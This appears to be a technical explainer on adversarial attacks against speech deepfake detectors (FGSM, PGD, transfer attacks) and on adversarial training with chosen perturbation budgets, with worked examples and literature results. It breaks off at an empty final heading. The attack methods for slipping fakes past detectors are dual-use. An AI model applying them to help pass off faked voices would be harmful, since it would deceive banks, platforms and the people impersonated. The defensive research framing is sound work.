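# Adversarial training of speech spoofing detectors and the choice of perturbation size

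## Speech spoofing detectors and adversarial examples

A speech spoofing detector, also called a countermeasure, is a model that scores how likely a voice recording is to be real human speech. Real speech is called bona fide. Spoofed speech is synthesised from text, converted by software from another person's voice, or played back from a recording of the real person. Detectors make few errors on the older benchmarks, but an attacker who can compute how a detector responds to small changes in its input can often find a change that reverses the decision and leaves the speech sounding the same. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer computes such changes during training and teaches the detector to classify the altered recordings correctly. The developer must choose a limit on the size of these changes, called the perturbation budget, which affects both how robust the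 detector becomes and how well it still works on unaltered recordings.

### Where the detector sits

Much of the work on spoofing detectors comes from automatic speaker verification, which checks whether a speaker, such as a caller to a bank, is who they claim to be. A verifier measures how close a new recording is to the enrolled speaker's voice, and a good imitation is designed to be close. *Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (Khan, Malik and colleagues, 2022) divides attacks by how they reach the system. Physical access attacks, such as replayed recordings, go through the microphone, while logical access attacks feed synthetic or converted speech directly into the system.

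ASVspoof is a series of public challenges in spoofing detection. Its organisers, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), report in *ASVspoof 5* that a standard verifier had an error rate of 5% when the impostors were people using their own voices, and far higher rates when they were spoofed recordings. Developers can add a spoofing detector so that the system accepts a caller only if the voice matches and the speech is real. Some train one model for both jobs, but the leading entries in the challenge's combined track all fused a separate verifier and detector. Fusion helps little if the detector is weak. One fused baseline scored 0.681 on the track's metric, where lower is better, while the same verifier paired with a detector that gave random outputs scored 0.687.

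A detector can also work alone. For example, a platform that screens uploaded clips for faked speeches only needs to check whether the speech is real, since there is no claimed identity to verify. The experiments on adversarial training mostly concern this stand-alone task.

### What the detector reads

The traditional design has a front end, which turns the sound into features, and a back end, which classifies them. The features are usually spectral, meaning that the front end cuts the recording into short overlapping frames and measures the energy at each frequency in each frame. *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of Automatic Speaker Verification* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) used detectors of this type. Their input was a log power spectrum of 863 frequency values in each of 600 frames, about half a million numbers per recording.

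Later detectors read the raw waveform, a sequence of air-pressure samples. Two of them, RawNet2 and AASIST, recur throughout the literature. As baselines in ASVspoof 5, they took in 64,000 samples, or four seconds of speech. *GLAD* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's later move to large speech models such as XLS-R and WavLM, which are pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled speech. In these newer detectors, the pretrained model takes in the waveform, and a smaller classifier works on the model's representation of it.

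An attacker computes changes to the model's input, which may be a waveform or a spectrum. An altered waveform can be played directly, but an altered spectrum must first be converted back into sound, which Liu and colleagues did by combining theirs with the phase of the original recording.

### The equal error rate

A detector classifies a recording as bona fide if its score is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold makes the detector accept fewer fakes but reject more real recordings. To compare detectors without having to agree on a threshold, researchers report the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of real recordings wrongly rejected equals the share of fakes wrongly accepted.

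Suppose a detector gives five real recordings the scores 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.35, and five fakes the scores 0.55, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.70, it rejects two real recordings and accepts no fakes. At 0.18, it rejects no real recordings and accepts three fakes. At 0.50, it rejects one of the five real recordings and accepts one of the five fakes. Both error rates are then 20%, so the equal error rate (EER) is 20%. A detector that assigned scores at random would have an EER near 50%.

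An attacker might now alter the fakes so that they score 0.99, 0.97, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.60, while the real recordings keep their old scores. The two error rates meet at a threshold of 0.88, where the detector rejects four of the five real recordings and accepts four of the five fakes, so the EER is 80%. The EER depends only on the order of the scores, and it is this high because most of the fakes now score higher than most of the real recordings. Liu and colleagues, whose strongest attacks pushed the EER above 85%, interpret such values as a sign that the detector's decisions have been reversed.

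The attacked EER of 80% occurs at a threshold of 0.88, which no operator would set. The operator in this example chose 0.50 before the attack, and at that threshold the detector now accepts all five fakes and still rejects just one real recording. The attacked EER therefore measures how thoroughly the attack has reordered the scores, not the error rate at a fixed threshold. An EER above 50% also doesn't prove that anyone attacked the detector. In *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025), a waveform detector called RawGAT-ST had an EER of 52.5% on unaltered recordings from the internet because they were too unlike its training data.

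### Test sets and current clean error

Most of the evidence comes from a few public test sets. The descriptions of the older sets follow *Audio Anti-Spoofing Detection* (Li, Ahmadiadli and Zhang, 2024).

- ASVspoof 2019 LA (logical access) holds clean studio speech and fakes from 19 synthesis and conversion algorithms, 13 of which appear only in the test part. A separate part of ASVspoof 2019 covers replayed speech.
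- ASVspoof 2021 LA sends similar material through real telephone systems, with their codecs (compression formats) and varying transmission quality.
- ASVspoof 2021 DF (deepfake) applies lossy compression to fakes from more than a hundred algorithms.
- ASVspoof 5, from 2024, draws on volunteers' recordings made on many devices, with 138,688 real and 542,086 spoofed test recordings in its stand-alone track.
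- In-the-Wild contains 19,963 real and 11,816 fake clips of celebrities and politicians, which its makers collected from social networks and video platforms.

Dowerah and colleagues tested published detectors on all of these sets. The detectors below were trained only on ASVspoof 2019, so the other columns show how well they generalise to other data. The figures are EERs in per cent, with no attacks added by the testers.

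| Detector | Reads | 2019 | 2021 LA | 2021 DF | ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | waveform | 4.59 | 9.48 | 22.38 | 40.67 | 49.00 |
| AASIST | waveform | 0.82 | 11.46 | 21.07 | 35.53 | 43.00 |
| Wav2Vec2-AASIST | waveform, pretrained model | 0.22 | 0.82 | 6.63 | 16.24 | 11.19 |
| XLSR+SLS | waveform, pretrained model | 0.23 | 2.86 | 1.91 | 18.76 | 7.45 |
| XLSR-Mamba | waveform, pretrained model | 0.42 | 0.93 | 1.88 | 14.40 | 6.70 |

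The best detectors already make almost no errors on ASVspoof 2019, so a defence that adds one percentage point of clean error there multiplies a good detector's error several times over. The waveform models do much worse on data unlike their training data, and on In-the-Wild they are close to guessing. *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) argues that detectors learn cues peculiar to their training set instead of general properties of synthetic speech, which would explain results across the whole ASVspoof series. More suitable training data helps only to a limited extent. When Wang and colleagues trained AASIST on the training part of ASVspoof 5, it still had an EER of 29% on the test part. The best entry built on pretrained speech models reached 2.59%.

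Most of these error rates have since fallen quickly. Zhao and colleagues, again training only on ASVspoof 2019 LA, reduced the EER to 1.31% on 2021 DF and 5.44% on In-the-Wild, though their 1.88% on 2021 LA is higher than Wav2Vec2-AASIST's 0.82%. *DetectZoo* (2026) lists 1.20% on In-the-Wild for a detector built on a larger version of XLS-R. On ASVspoof 5, the commercial detectors in the 2025 benchmark had EERs of roughly 10 to 16%. By November 2026, their EERs on the same leaderboard ranged from 0.38 to 0.79%, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026). In it, the vendor Neural Defend reports 0.14% for its own model.

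Most experiments on adversarial robustness use detectors much weaker than these. Recent work often uses XLSR-AASIST, which joins XLS-R to the AASIST classifier. After a shortened training run in Alavi (2026), *Training Speech Deepfake Detectors Against Worst-Case Filters*, it had clean EERs of 0.5% on 2019 LA, 1.6% on 2021 LA and 11.0% on In-the-Wild.

### Imitations and adversarial examples

The maker of an ordinary spoof aims only to make it sound like a particular person. Detectors pick up traces left by imperfect synthesis or by a loudspeaker and a second microphone. An adversarial example starts from a finished recording, usually a fake, and adds a change that the attacker has computed from a detector's responses. The change need not improve the imitation. In a small test, Liu and colleagues played five listeners 50 pairs of original and attacked recordings, together with a reference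 copy of one recording from each pair, and asked which of the pair sounded more like the reference. The listeners were right 48.4% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. The same kind of change was enough to reverse the detectors' decisions.

The distinction between ordinary spoofs and adversarial examples is less clear in ASVspoof 5. Its contributors tuned their synthesis systems until the fakes got past a set of stand-in detectors, so detectors influenced even its plain spoofs. For seven of the 16 attack types in the test part, they also passed the fakes through adversarial filters, which are short filters optimised to mislead a detector, a speaker verifier or both. The ASVspoof 5 figures above are therefore not entirely clean, unlike the others.

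### FGSM and PGD

Let x stand for the numbers that the detector reads, y for the true label and θ for the detector's weights. Loss(θ, x, y) is the quantity that training drives down; it is large when the detector is confidently wrong. Training holds the recordings fixed and adjusts θ to lower the loss. An attack holds θ fixed and adjusts the recording to raise it:

maximise Loss(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

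Here δ is the perturbation and ε is the perturbation budget. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute value among the entries of δ, so the condition allows every number in the input to change by at most ε.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Liu and colleagues take from a 2014 paper by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, answers this in one step:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ Loss(θ, x, y))

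The gradient ∇ₓ Loss lists, for each input number, how fast the loss rises as that number increases. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, as +1, −1 or 0, and x̃ is the adversarial example. *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) gives the same formula with the audio signal in place of x.

The size of the gradient can be discarded because the budget caps each entry of the perturbation at ε. If the loss were a linear function of the input with slopes g₁, g₂ and so on, a perturbation would raise it by g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …. This sum is largest when every entry moves the full ε in its own uphill direction, however shallow the slope. The loss then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. That sum has one term for each number in the input, so changes too small to hear can add up. With 64,000 samples, an average absolute slope of 0.01 and an ε of 0.001, the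 loss rises by 0.64.

A real detector's loss is curved, and one long step may overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Liu and colleagues take from a 2017 paper by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ Loss(θ, xₖ, y))), starting from x₀ = x, for k = 0, …, K − 1

The step size is α, and the number of steps is K. The clip function keeps each number within ε of its original value.

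A toy detector shows the difference. It takes two numbers, computes the score s = x₁ − (x₂ − 2)², and accepts a recording as bona fide if s is at least 1.9. A fake with input (1, 1.6) scores 0.84, so the detector rejects it. The perturbation budget is ε = 1. For a fake, the loss rises whenever the score rises, so the attacker can get the direction of the perturbation from the slopes of the score. At this input, the slopes are 1 for the first number and −2(x₂ − 2) = 0.8 for the second, both positive.

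FGSM adds the full budget to both numbers, giving (2, 2.6) and a score of 2 − 0.36 = 1.64. The second number is now above its best value of 2, and the detector still rejects the fake.

PGD with α = 0.4 first moves to (1.4, 2.0), where the score is 1.4. The second slope is zero there, so the next step changes only the first number and gives (1.8, 2.0). A third step would lead to (2.2, 2.0), but 2.2 is 1.2 away from the original value of 1, so clipping brings it back to 2. The score at (2, 2) is 2.0, and the fake passes. PGD reaches this higher score with the same budget as the other attack.

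PGD can still get stuck at a point from which every short step lowers the loss. Liu and colleagues therefore ran it from five random starting points inside the perturbation budget and kept the result with the highest loss. With ten steps per run, this takes 50 gradient computations per recording, compared with one for FGSM. The extra computation matters in training, which requires thousands of adversarial examples.

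As written, both formulas apply to real recordings as well as fakes, and they lower the score of a real recording. Studies differ in which recordings they alter. Alavi, for example, attacks only the fakes, since a criminal gains nothing from having real speech rejected. Attacking both classes moves both sets of scores towards each other, so EERs measured under the two kinds of attack are not directly comparable.

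### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the detector's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients exactly, as FGSM and PGD require. Attackers can plausibly get this access, since nine of the 12 open-source detectors in the benchmark of Dowerah and colleagues have public code repositories, and anyone who deploys such a model unchanged in effect makes its gradients public. The vendor of a closed commercial detector reveals much less.

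A transfer attack does not require the target's weights. The attacker computes adversarial examples on another model, the substitute, and hopes that they also work on the target. The attacker needs only some knowledge of the task and data for training the substitute, either from public datasets or from the target's outputs on test recordings. Liu and colleagues tested transfer attacks between three spectral detectors and found that they worked in every pairing. Examples computed on the largest model were the most effective, and they worked better against a smaller model of the same design than against one of a different design.

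An attack built on a substitute model succeeds less often the more the substitute differs from the target. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) measured this for detectors of faked images, not speech. PGD succeeded in 99.6% of white-box attempts, 89.8% when the target was a different model, and 66.7% when the target's training data differed too. FGSM succeeded in 71.7%, 56.5% and 49.2% of attempts in the same three settings.

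The adversarial filters in ASVspoof 5 are transfer attacks on the entrants' detectors, which the filters' contributors had no access to. In the organisers' later analysis of the results, *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) still found that performance degraded under adversarial attacks. A low EER on that test set is therefore some evidence that a detector resists filters made for other detectors, but it does not show how the detector would perform against a filter optimised for it.

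In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows the defence and designs the attack around it. If the defender smooths each recording before scoring it, an adaptive attacker computes the gradient through the smoothing step as well. Adversarial training adds no separate component to get around, because the defence is in the weights. An adaptive attacker must at least compute the attack afresh on the adversarially trained weights, which is what Alavi means by "adaptive". Reusing adversarial examples computed on the undefended detector is only a transfer attack, which is usually weaker. For all twelve filter-trained configurations that Alavi tested, filters carried over from the standard detector did less harm than filters optimised against the trained detector itself.

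## What the perturbation budget limits and how it is measured

FGSM and PGD search for a harmful change within a perturbation budget ε. Published budgets for attacks on spoofing detectors range from 0.0001 to 5, and a larger number does not always mean a more audible change. In the listening test of Liu and colleagues, five people could not tell speech altered with a budget of 5 from the original. *WaveGuard* (2021), a study of attacks on speech recognition, describes a budget equivalent to 0.015 as "fairly perceptible". The two numbers limit different quantities, so interpreting a budget requires knowing the norm, which defines the size of a change, and the representation of the sound, such as a waveform or a spectrum.

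### Norm balls

An attacker with budget ε may choose any altered input from the set

B(x, ε) = {x + δ : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε}

Mathematicians call this set the norm ball of radius ε around x. Most work on audio uses one of two norms. The L∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ in the formulas above, caps the change to each number separately. The L2 norm combines all the changes:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

An L2 budget caps the total energy of the change, so the attacker may alter a few numbers a lot if the others stay nearly fixed. The L2 and L∞ definitions are still standard. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) describes an attacker who starts with a fake waveform and must find a perturbation inside an L2 or L∞ ball that raises the detector's bona fide score to its threshold.

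The choice of norm changes which perturbation raises the loss most. Suppose the loss rises by 3 per unit of change in one input number and by 4 per unit in another. With an L∞ budget of 1, the attacker changes both numbers by 1, and the loss rises by 7. With an L2 budget of 1, the best perturbation is (0.6, 0.8), which is proportional to the slopes, and the loss rises by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. In general, the best L2 perturbation for a linear loss is ε · g/‖g‖₂, where ε is the budget and g is the gradient.

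For long inputs, the same ε allows a much larger total perturbation under the L∞ norm than under the L2 norm. A perturbation that changes each of n numbers by ε has an L2 norm of ε√n, which is about 253ε for a waveform of 64,000 samples. An L2 budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change a single sample by 0.1 and leave the others unchanged, which an L∞ budget of 0.001 does not allow.

Some attacks have no budget. They search for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, and their settings do not limit its size. *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* uses two such attacks, C&W with a "confidence" between 0 and 50 and DeepFool with an "overshoot" between 0.005 and 0.05.

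### Training budget, attack budget and audibility

Researchers use ε for two separate budgets. The training budget limits how much a developer changes the training examples, and the attack budget limits how much an attacker can change the audio in a test. Only a listening test can establish the largest change that listeners fail to notice, but papers often treat the attack budget as if it also marked that limit.

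Kawa, Plata and Syga (2022), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection*, used a listening test to set their attack budgets. Ten volunteers rated the quality of recordings attacked at various strengths. The lowest budget is the level at which the volunteers noticed no distortion, and the two higher budgets are levels at which they heard slight background noise. The budgets apply to the waveform and are 0.0005, 0.00075 and 0.001 in the L∞ norm for FGSM, and 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 for an L2 version of PGD.

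In other work, the training and test budgets differ. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Hear You*, trained a detector with a budget of 0.005 on spectral magnitudes but tested it with attacks of 0.001 on the same magnitudes and 0.0001 on the waveform. They judged audibility by how quiet the perturbations were compared with the speech. Alavi trained detectors against filters with energy budgets of 0.25, 1 and 4 but set no energy budget for the attacker in the tests, where only weight decay, a standard penalty on large coefficients, restrained the filters.

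A training budget can reasonably allow perturbations that listeners would notice, because the training examples only need to keep their correct labels. An attacker may also accept audible distortion if no person will hear the recording, a point Panariello, Ge and colleagues (2023) make in *Malafide* about detectors that work alone. When a speaker verifier also checks the recording, the attacker must preserve the imitated voice well enough to pass that check.

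### Converting waveform budgets

Audio software usually scales a waveform so that every sample lies between −1 and 1. A 16-bit file divides this range into 65,536 steps, each about 0.00003 wide. A change of 0.001 therefore equals about 33 steps, and 0.0001 about three. Papers on speech recognition often state L∞ budgets directly in steps. The *WaveGuard* experiments start at 500 steps (0.015), and the paper cites budgets of 100 (0.003) and 400 (0.012) from earlier work.

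The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the perturbation with the speech:

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(RMS of the speech / RMS of the perturbation)

RMS, the root mean square, is the square root of the average squared sample. SNR is expressed in decibels (dB), and a higher value means a quieter perturbation. Six decibels correspond to a factor of two in amplitude, and 20 dB to a factor of ten.

This example and the conversions below assume speech with an RMS of 0.05. FGSM changes practically every sample by the full ε, so the RMS of its perturbation is ε. With ε = 0.001, the SNR is 20 · log₁₀(50) = 34 dB. If the speech had an RMS of only 0.01, the same budget would give 20 dB. A fixed waveform budget therefore permits relatively more noise in quiet recordings. PGD may leave some samples short of the limit, so its SNR can be higher.

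On these assumptions, the FGSM budgets of Kawa and colleagues give SNRs of 40 to 34 dB. Their L2 budgets are numerically at least 100 times larger because they limit a sum over about four seconds of sound, or 64,000 samples. If the change is spread evenly, an L2 budget of 0.1 allows about 0.0004 per sample (0.1/√64,000). The range from 0.1 to 0.2 then corresponds to 42 to 36 dB, so these perturbations are slightly quieter than the FGSM ones. The conversion depends on the length of the recording. In one second of sound, the same budget of 0.1 would allow 0.0008 per sample.

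Zhang and colleagues set a waveform budget of 0.0001, which converts to an SNR of 54 dB, but they measured 58.4 dB. Part of the difference may come from louder speech. Their main attack also takes only two steps of 0.00004, so if it starts from the original recording, it can change a sample by at most 0.00008, which is less than the budget allows. Alavi sets the additive noise in a comparison experiment at an SNR of 30 dB, which is an RMS of about 0.0016 for speech at the assumed level.

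At the other extreme, *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* uses FGSM budgets from 0.001 to 0.2. If these are changes to a waveform between −1 and 1, the largest has four times the amplitude of speech with an RMS of 0.05, which gives an SNR of −12 dB. The paper checks audio quality only at the smallest FGSM budget, 0.001. If no sample changes by more than 0.001, the mean squared error cannot exceed 0.000001, but the reported values for FGSM lie between 0.0017 and 0.0098. The errors and the budget must therefore be on different scales, so the check provides little information about how the attacked waveforms sound.

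### Converting spectral and filter budgets

How large a perturbation a budget on spectral magnitudes allows depends on the frame length, the window that fades each frame in and out, and how the software scales the result. For example, with 512-sample frames, the common Hann window and no rescaling, white noise with an RMS of 0.00007 has spectral magnitudes of about 0.001. Zhang and colleagues measured an SNR of 68.7 dB for their spectral budget of 0.001. Although this budget is numerically ten times their waveform budget, the resulting perturbation has less than a third of the amplitude.

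Liu and colleagues set their budgets of 0.1, 1 and 5 on a log power spectrum, where adding a constant multiplies the power. They do not state the base or scale of the logarithm. If the values are in decibels, adding 5 multiplies the power at one frequency in one frame by 3.2 and the amplitude by 1.8, while subtracting 5 divides them by the same factors. If the logarithm is natural, adding 5 multiplies the power by 148. In both cases the limit is relative, so it allows large absolute changes in loud parts of the spectrum and very small ones in nearly silent parts.

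If the unit is decibels and every entry changes by the full 5, so that entries holding half the energy rise and the rest fall, the altered spectrum has an SNR of only about 4 dB. The sound probably changes less, because the usual conversion back to a waveform averages overlapping frames, and changes that differ from one frame to the next partly cancel. Each frame covers 1,724 samples and the next begins about 130 samples later, so about 13 frames overlap at any moment.

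A filter replaces each sample with a weighted sum of that sample and its neighbours. Alavi fixes the weight of the sample itself at 1 and defines the energy budget as the sum of the squares of all the other weights. If the input is white (has equal energy at all frequencies), the energy of the change equals the budget times the energy of the input. With a budget of 0.25, the change can have half the amplitude of the signal, which is 6 dB below it. With a budget of 1, the change can be as strong as the signal, and with a budget of 4 it can be 6 dB stronger. Speech is far from white, so the actual SNR depends on which frequencies the filter alters.

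The table lists these conversions. Except for the measured values, they are calculated for speech at RMS 0.05, a waveform of 64,000 samples with values between −1 and 1, and an attack that uses its whole budget.

| Source | Stated budget | Approximate SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.001, L∞, spectral magnitude | 68.7 dB, measured |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.0001, L∞, waveform | 54 dB (58.4 dB measured) |
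| Kawa and colleagues | 0.1 to 0.2, L2, waveform | 42 to 36 dB |
| Kawa and colleagues | 0.0005 to 0.001, L∞, waveform | 40 to 34 dB |
| Alavi, additive noise | 30 dB | 30 dB |
| *WaveGuard* | 500 steps, L∞, waveform | 10 dB |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.1, 1 and 5, L∞, log power spectrum | 39, 19 and 4 dB, if in decibels and before conversion to sound |
| Alavi, filters | 0.25, 1 and 4, energy | 6, 0 and −6 dB, for white input |

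### How error grew with the budget in 2019

Liu and colleagues ran one of the earliest studies of adversarial attacks on spoofing detectors, testing every attack at three budgets. They trained three detectors on ASVspoof 2019 LA: two light convolutional networks (LCNNs), with 10 million and 0.51 million weights, and SENet12, a small residual network with 0.48 million. The attacks were white-box and used the test part of the same dataset. For PGD, they set the step size according to the budget, so a budget of 1 was divided into ten steps of 0.1. The figures are EERs in per cent.

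| Detector | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 1 | PGD, ε = 1 | FGSM, ε = 5 | PGD, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large LCNN | 3.9 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 36.5 | 54.4 | 48.5 | 93.1 |
| Small LCNN | 6.2 | 7.6 | 17.4 | 34.7 | 73.6 | 48.4 | 89.8 |
| SENet12 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 13.9 | 24.9 | 62.7 | 51.6 | 87.2 |

At the smallest budget, the large LCNN lost little accuracy even under PGD. At ten times that budget, its EER rose above 50%. The detector would have looked nearly robust if tested only at the smaller budget and useless if tested only at the larger one. How the detectors rank also depends on the budget. Under PGD, the large LCNN had the lowest EER of the three at 0.1 and 1 but the highest at 5.

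At the largest budget, FGSM brought the error of all three detectors close to 50%, while PGD largely reversed their ranking of real and fake recordings. Both attacks had the same budget at each level, so the difference comes from how effectively each attack used it. A low error under FGSM is therefore weak evidence that no harmful perturbation exists within the budget.

A larger budget can make FGSM less effective. Kawa and colleagues attacked an LCNN that had a clean EER of 2.3%. FGSM raised the EER to 81.3% with a budget of 0.0005 but only to 70.7% with 0.001. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack cannot become weaker as the budget grows, but FGSM can because its single step may overshoot. Under PGD, the same detector's EER rose from 95.0% to 97.9% as the L2 budget grew from 0.1 to 0.2.

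### Whether a norm measures audibility

The best evidence that the attacks of Liu and colleagues were hard to hear is their own listening test, which used the most harmful setting for the large LCNN, PGD with a budget of 5. If all five listeners judged all 50 pairs, the reported 48.4% accuracy is 121 correct answers out of 250. If the answers are also independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 42 to 55%. A listener who heard the difference in one pair out of ten and guessed the rest would be right 55% of the time, so the test cannot rule out that a few of the perturbations were audible, but it makes it unlikely that most of them were.

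Kawa and colleagues supplemented their volunteers' ratings with mel-cepstral distortion, which measures how far the smoothed spectra of two recordings differ. For recordings on which the attack succeeded, the distortion averaged 2.60, 3.46 and 4.18 at the three FGSM budgets and 2.45, 3.64 and 4.50 at the three PGD budgets. These averages are close at each level, although the numerical values of the budgets are very different. When the budgets are converted to SNR, PGD is about 2 dB quieter than FGSM at every level, yet it caused more distortion at the two higher levels, so which perturbation counts as larger can depend on the measure used.

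How well a norm predicts what people hear depends on the kind of change made to the audio. In *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023), a study of attacks on speaker recognition, 30 students rated how similar the speaker sounded in original and altered clips. The researchers then calculated rank correlations between the ratings and the norms of the changes. A correlation of −1 would mean that a larger norm always went with a lower rating, and 0 would mean that there was no relation.

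| Change to the speech | L2 norm | L∞ norm |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | −0.93 | −0.92 |
| Added environmental sounds | −0.28 | −0.48 |
| Altered pitch or rhythm | −0.10 | −0.01 |

Both norms ranked the noisy clips almost as the listeners did, but they were nearly useless for clips with altered pitch and rhythm. A slight change of speed shifts every later sample, which can produce a large norm without making the speaker sound different. The listeners rated how similar the speaker sounded, so the correlations do not show how large a change must be to be noticeable.

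Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in a larger study of music, *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*. They asked 200 volunteers to compare original clips with altered versions, using changes including noise, pitch shifts and changes of speed. Across all the types of change, the correlation between SNR and perceived similarity was 0.18 for direct ratings and 0.26 when the volunteers chose which of two altered clips sounded closer to the original. Both studies suggest that a norm or SNR can help order perturbations of one kind but is a poor basis for comparing noise with a filter or a pitch shift.

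Even for added noise, the measured size of a perturbation depends on the formula. Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, examined a measure common in speech recognition research that compares the largest sample of the perturbation with the largest sample of the speech. By convention, researchers consider a value below −32 dB acceptable, but Vadillo and Santana's demonstration page includes perturbations at −32 and −35 dB that they describe as easily detectable. For example, speech with an RMS of 0.05 might peak at 0.3, and a perturbation 32 dB below that peak can reach 0.0075. If every sample changes by that amount, the SNR is only about 16 dB. The two measures differ this much because the speech peaks only briefly, while the perturbation is equally strong throughout.

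Steady noise is also easier to hear in the gaps between words, where no speech covers it. In *TransferBreaker* (2026), about four hours of Polish speech with adversarial noise at 27 dB SNR scored 3.0 on a scale that runs to about 4.5, mainly because of faint noise in the pauses. The score came from software that predicts listeners' ratings of speech quality. An attacker can instead shape the perturbation to follow the speech, so that louder sounds at nearby frequencies hide it, an effect called masking. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), listeners who compared shaped with unshaped perturbations found the shaped ones less distorted 91% of the time. Still, 83% reported noise in the shaped examples, compared with 6% for clean recordings. These perturbations had to survive simulated playback in a room, which requires larger changes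 than an attack on a digital file.

Filters show most clearly how far a waveform can change without sounding noisy. Speech sampled at 16 kHz contains frequencies up to 8 kHz. Suppose an idealised filter removes the top fifth of that range, everything above 6.4 kHz, and multiplies the amplitude of the rest by 1.25. The weight of the current sample is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, as Alavi requires, and the energy of the other weights is 0.8 × 1.25² − 1 = 0.25, which equals the smallest of Alavi's training budgets. Speech usually has little energy above 6.4 kHz, so the change to the waveform is mostly the 25% increase in amplitude, which gives an SNR of about 12 dB. Added noise at that level would be plainly audible as hiss, but the filtered speech would sound about 2 dB louder and a little duller.

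Panariello and colleagues show an adversarial filter, optimised against RawNet2, that weakens the sound around 450 Hz, 900 Hz, 1.3 kHz, 4 kHz and 8 kHz. They control distortion mainly through the number of filter weights, which ranges from 65 to 4,097, or 4 to 256 milliseconds of sound at 16 kHz. In informal listening tests, the shorter filters preserved the speech better, while the longer ones added audible reverberation. The longest distorted the voice so much that the fakes no longer passed a speaker verifier. Alavi's attacks use filters of 257 and 1,025 weights with no limit on their energy, and Alavi reports no listening test, so it is unclear how natural those fakes sound.

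## How adversarial training works and the first results on spoofing detectors

Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD inside the training loop, against the detector's current weights. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of ASV*, were among the first to try this on spoofing detectors. In their test, it restored most of the performance lost to the attack and barely reduced performance on clean speech. Kawa and colleagues later found a much larger drop on clean speech.

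### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training recordings. Adversarial training replaces each recording's loss with the highest loss that any permitted perturbation could cause:

minimise over θ: the average over all (x, y) of [ max Loss(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Here (x, y) is a training recording with its true label, and ε is the training budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) proposed this objective for image classifiers, building on older work in robust optimisation. FGSM and PGD approximately solve the inner maximisation. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the altered recordings.

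If the objective's value is close to zero, no perturbation within the budget can raise the loss much on the training recordings, whichever method the attacker uses to find it. But for a deep network, PGD gives only a lower bound on the inner maximum, so the loss may be low on the examples PGD finds and high on others that it misses. Mądry and colleagues looked for missed examples by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered closely, with no outliers. From this and related experiments, they conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not find much worse perturbations. Their evidence comes from small images, and the objective covers only the training recordings, so robustness on new recordings must still be tested.

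Changing the weights θ changes both the loss on the altered recording and which perturbation is the worst. The weight update ignores the second effect and treats the altered recording as fixed. Danskin's theorem justifies this when δ is the true maximiser, because at a maximum a slight shift in the best δ has no first-order effect on the loss. PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the justification is also approximate.

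### One training iteration

A basic iteration has five steps.

1. The training program draws a batch of recordings with their labels, for example 32 of them.
2. It holds the weights fixed and runs the attack on each recording, keeping every perturbation within the training budget.
3. It scores the altered recordings and computes the loss with their true labels. An altered fake still counts as a fake.
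4. It computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights and adjusts them to lower the loss.
5. It discards the altered recordings. The next batch faces an attack on the new weights.

A small example shows how the update differs from an ordinary one. Suppose a detector reads two numbers, computes the score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and accepts a recording as bona fide if s is above 0. Its loss on a fake is ln(1 + eˢ), the standard cross-entropy. The current weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 4, and the batch is one fake with the input (−2, −0.25). The fake scores −3, so the detector rejects it, with a loss of only 0.05.

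With a training budget of 0.5, the attack adds 0.5 to both numbers, because both weights are positive. The altered fake (−1.5, 0.25) scores −0.5, so the detector still rejects it, but the loss is now 0.47. With a learning rate of 1, the adversarial update changes the weights to 1.57 and 3.91. An ordinary update on the unaltered fake would have changed them to 1.09 and 4.01.

Both numbers are negative in the original fake, so ordinary training increases both weights. The attack can make the second number positive but not the first, so adversarial training shifts weight from the second to the first. A new attack produces a loss of 0.23 after the adversarial update and 0.42 after the ordinary one. Over thousands of iterations, the detector comes to rely less on cues that a perturbation within the budget can reverse.

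### Random noise and generative adversarial networks

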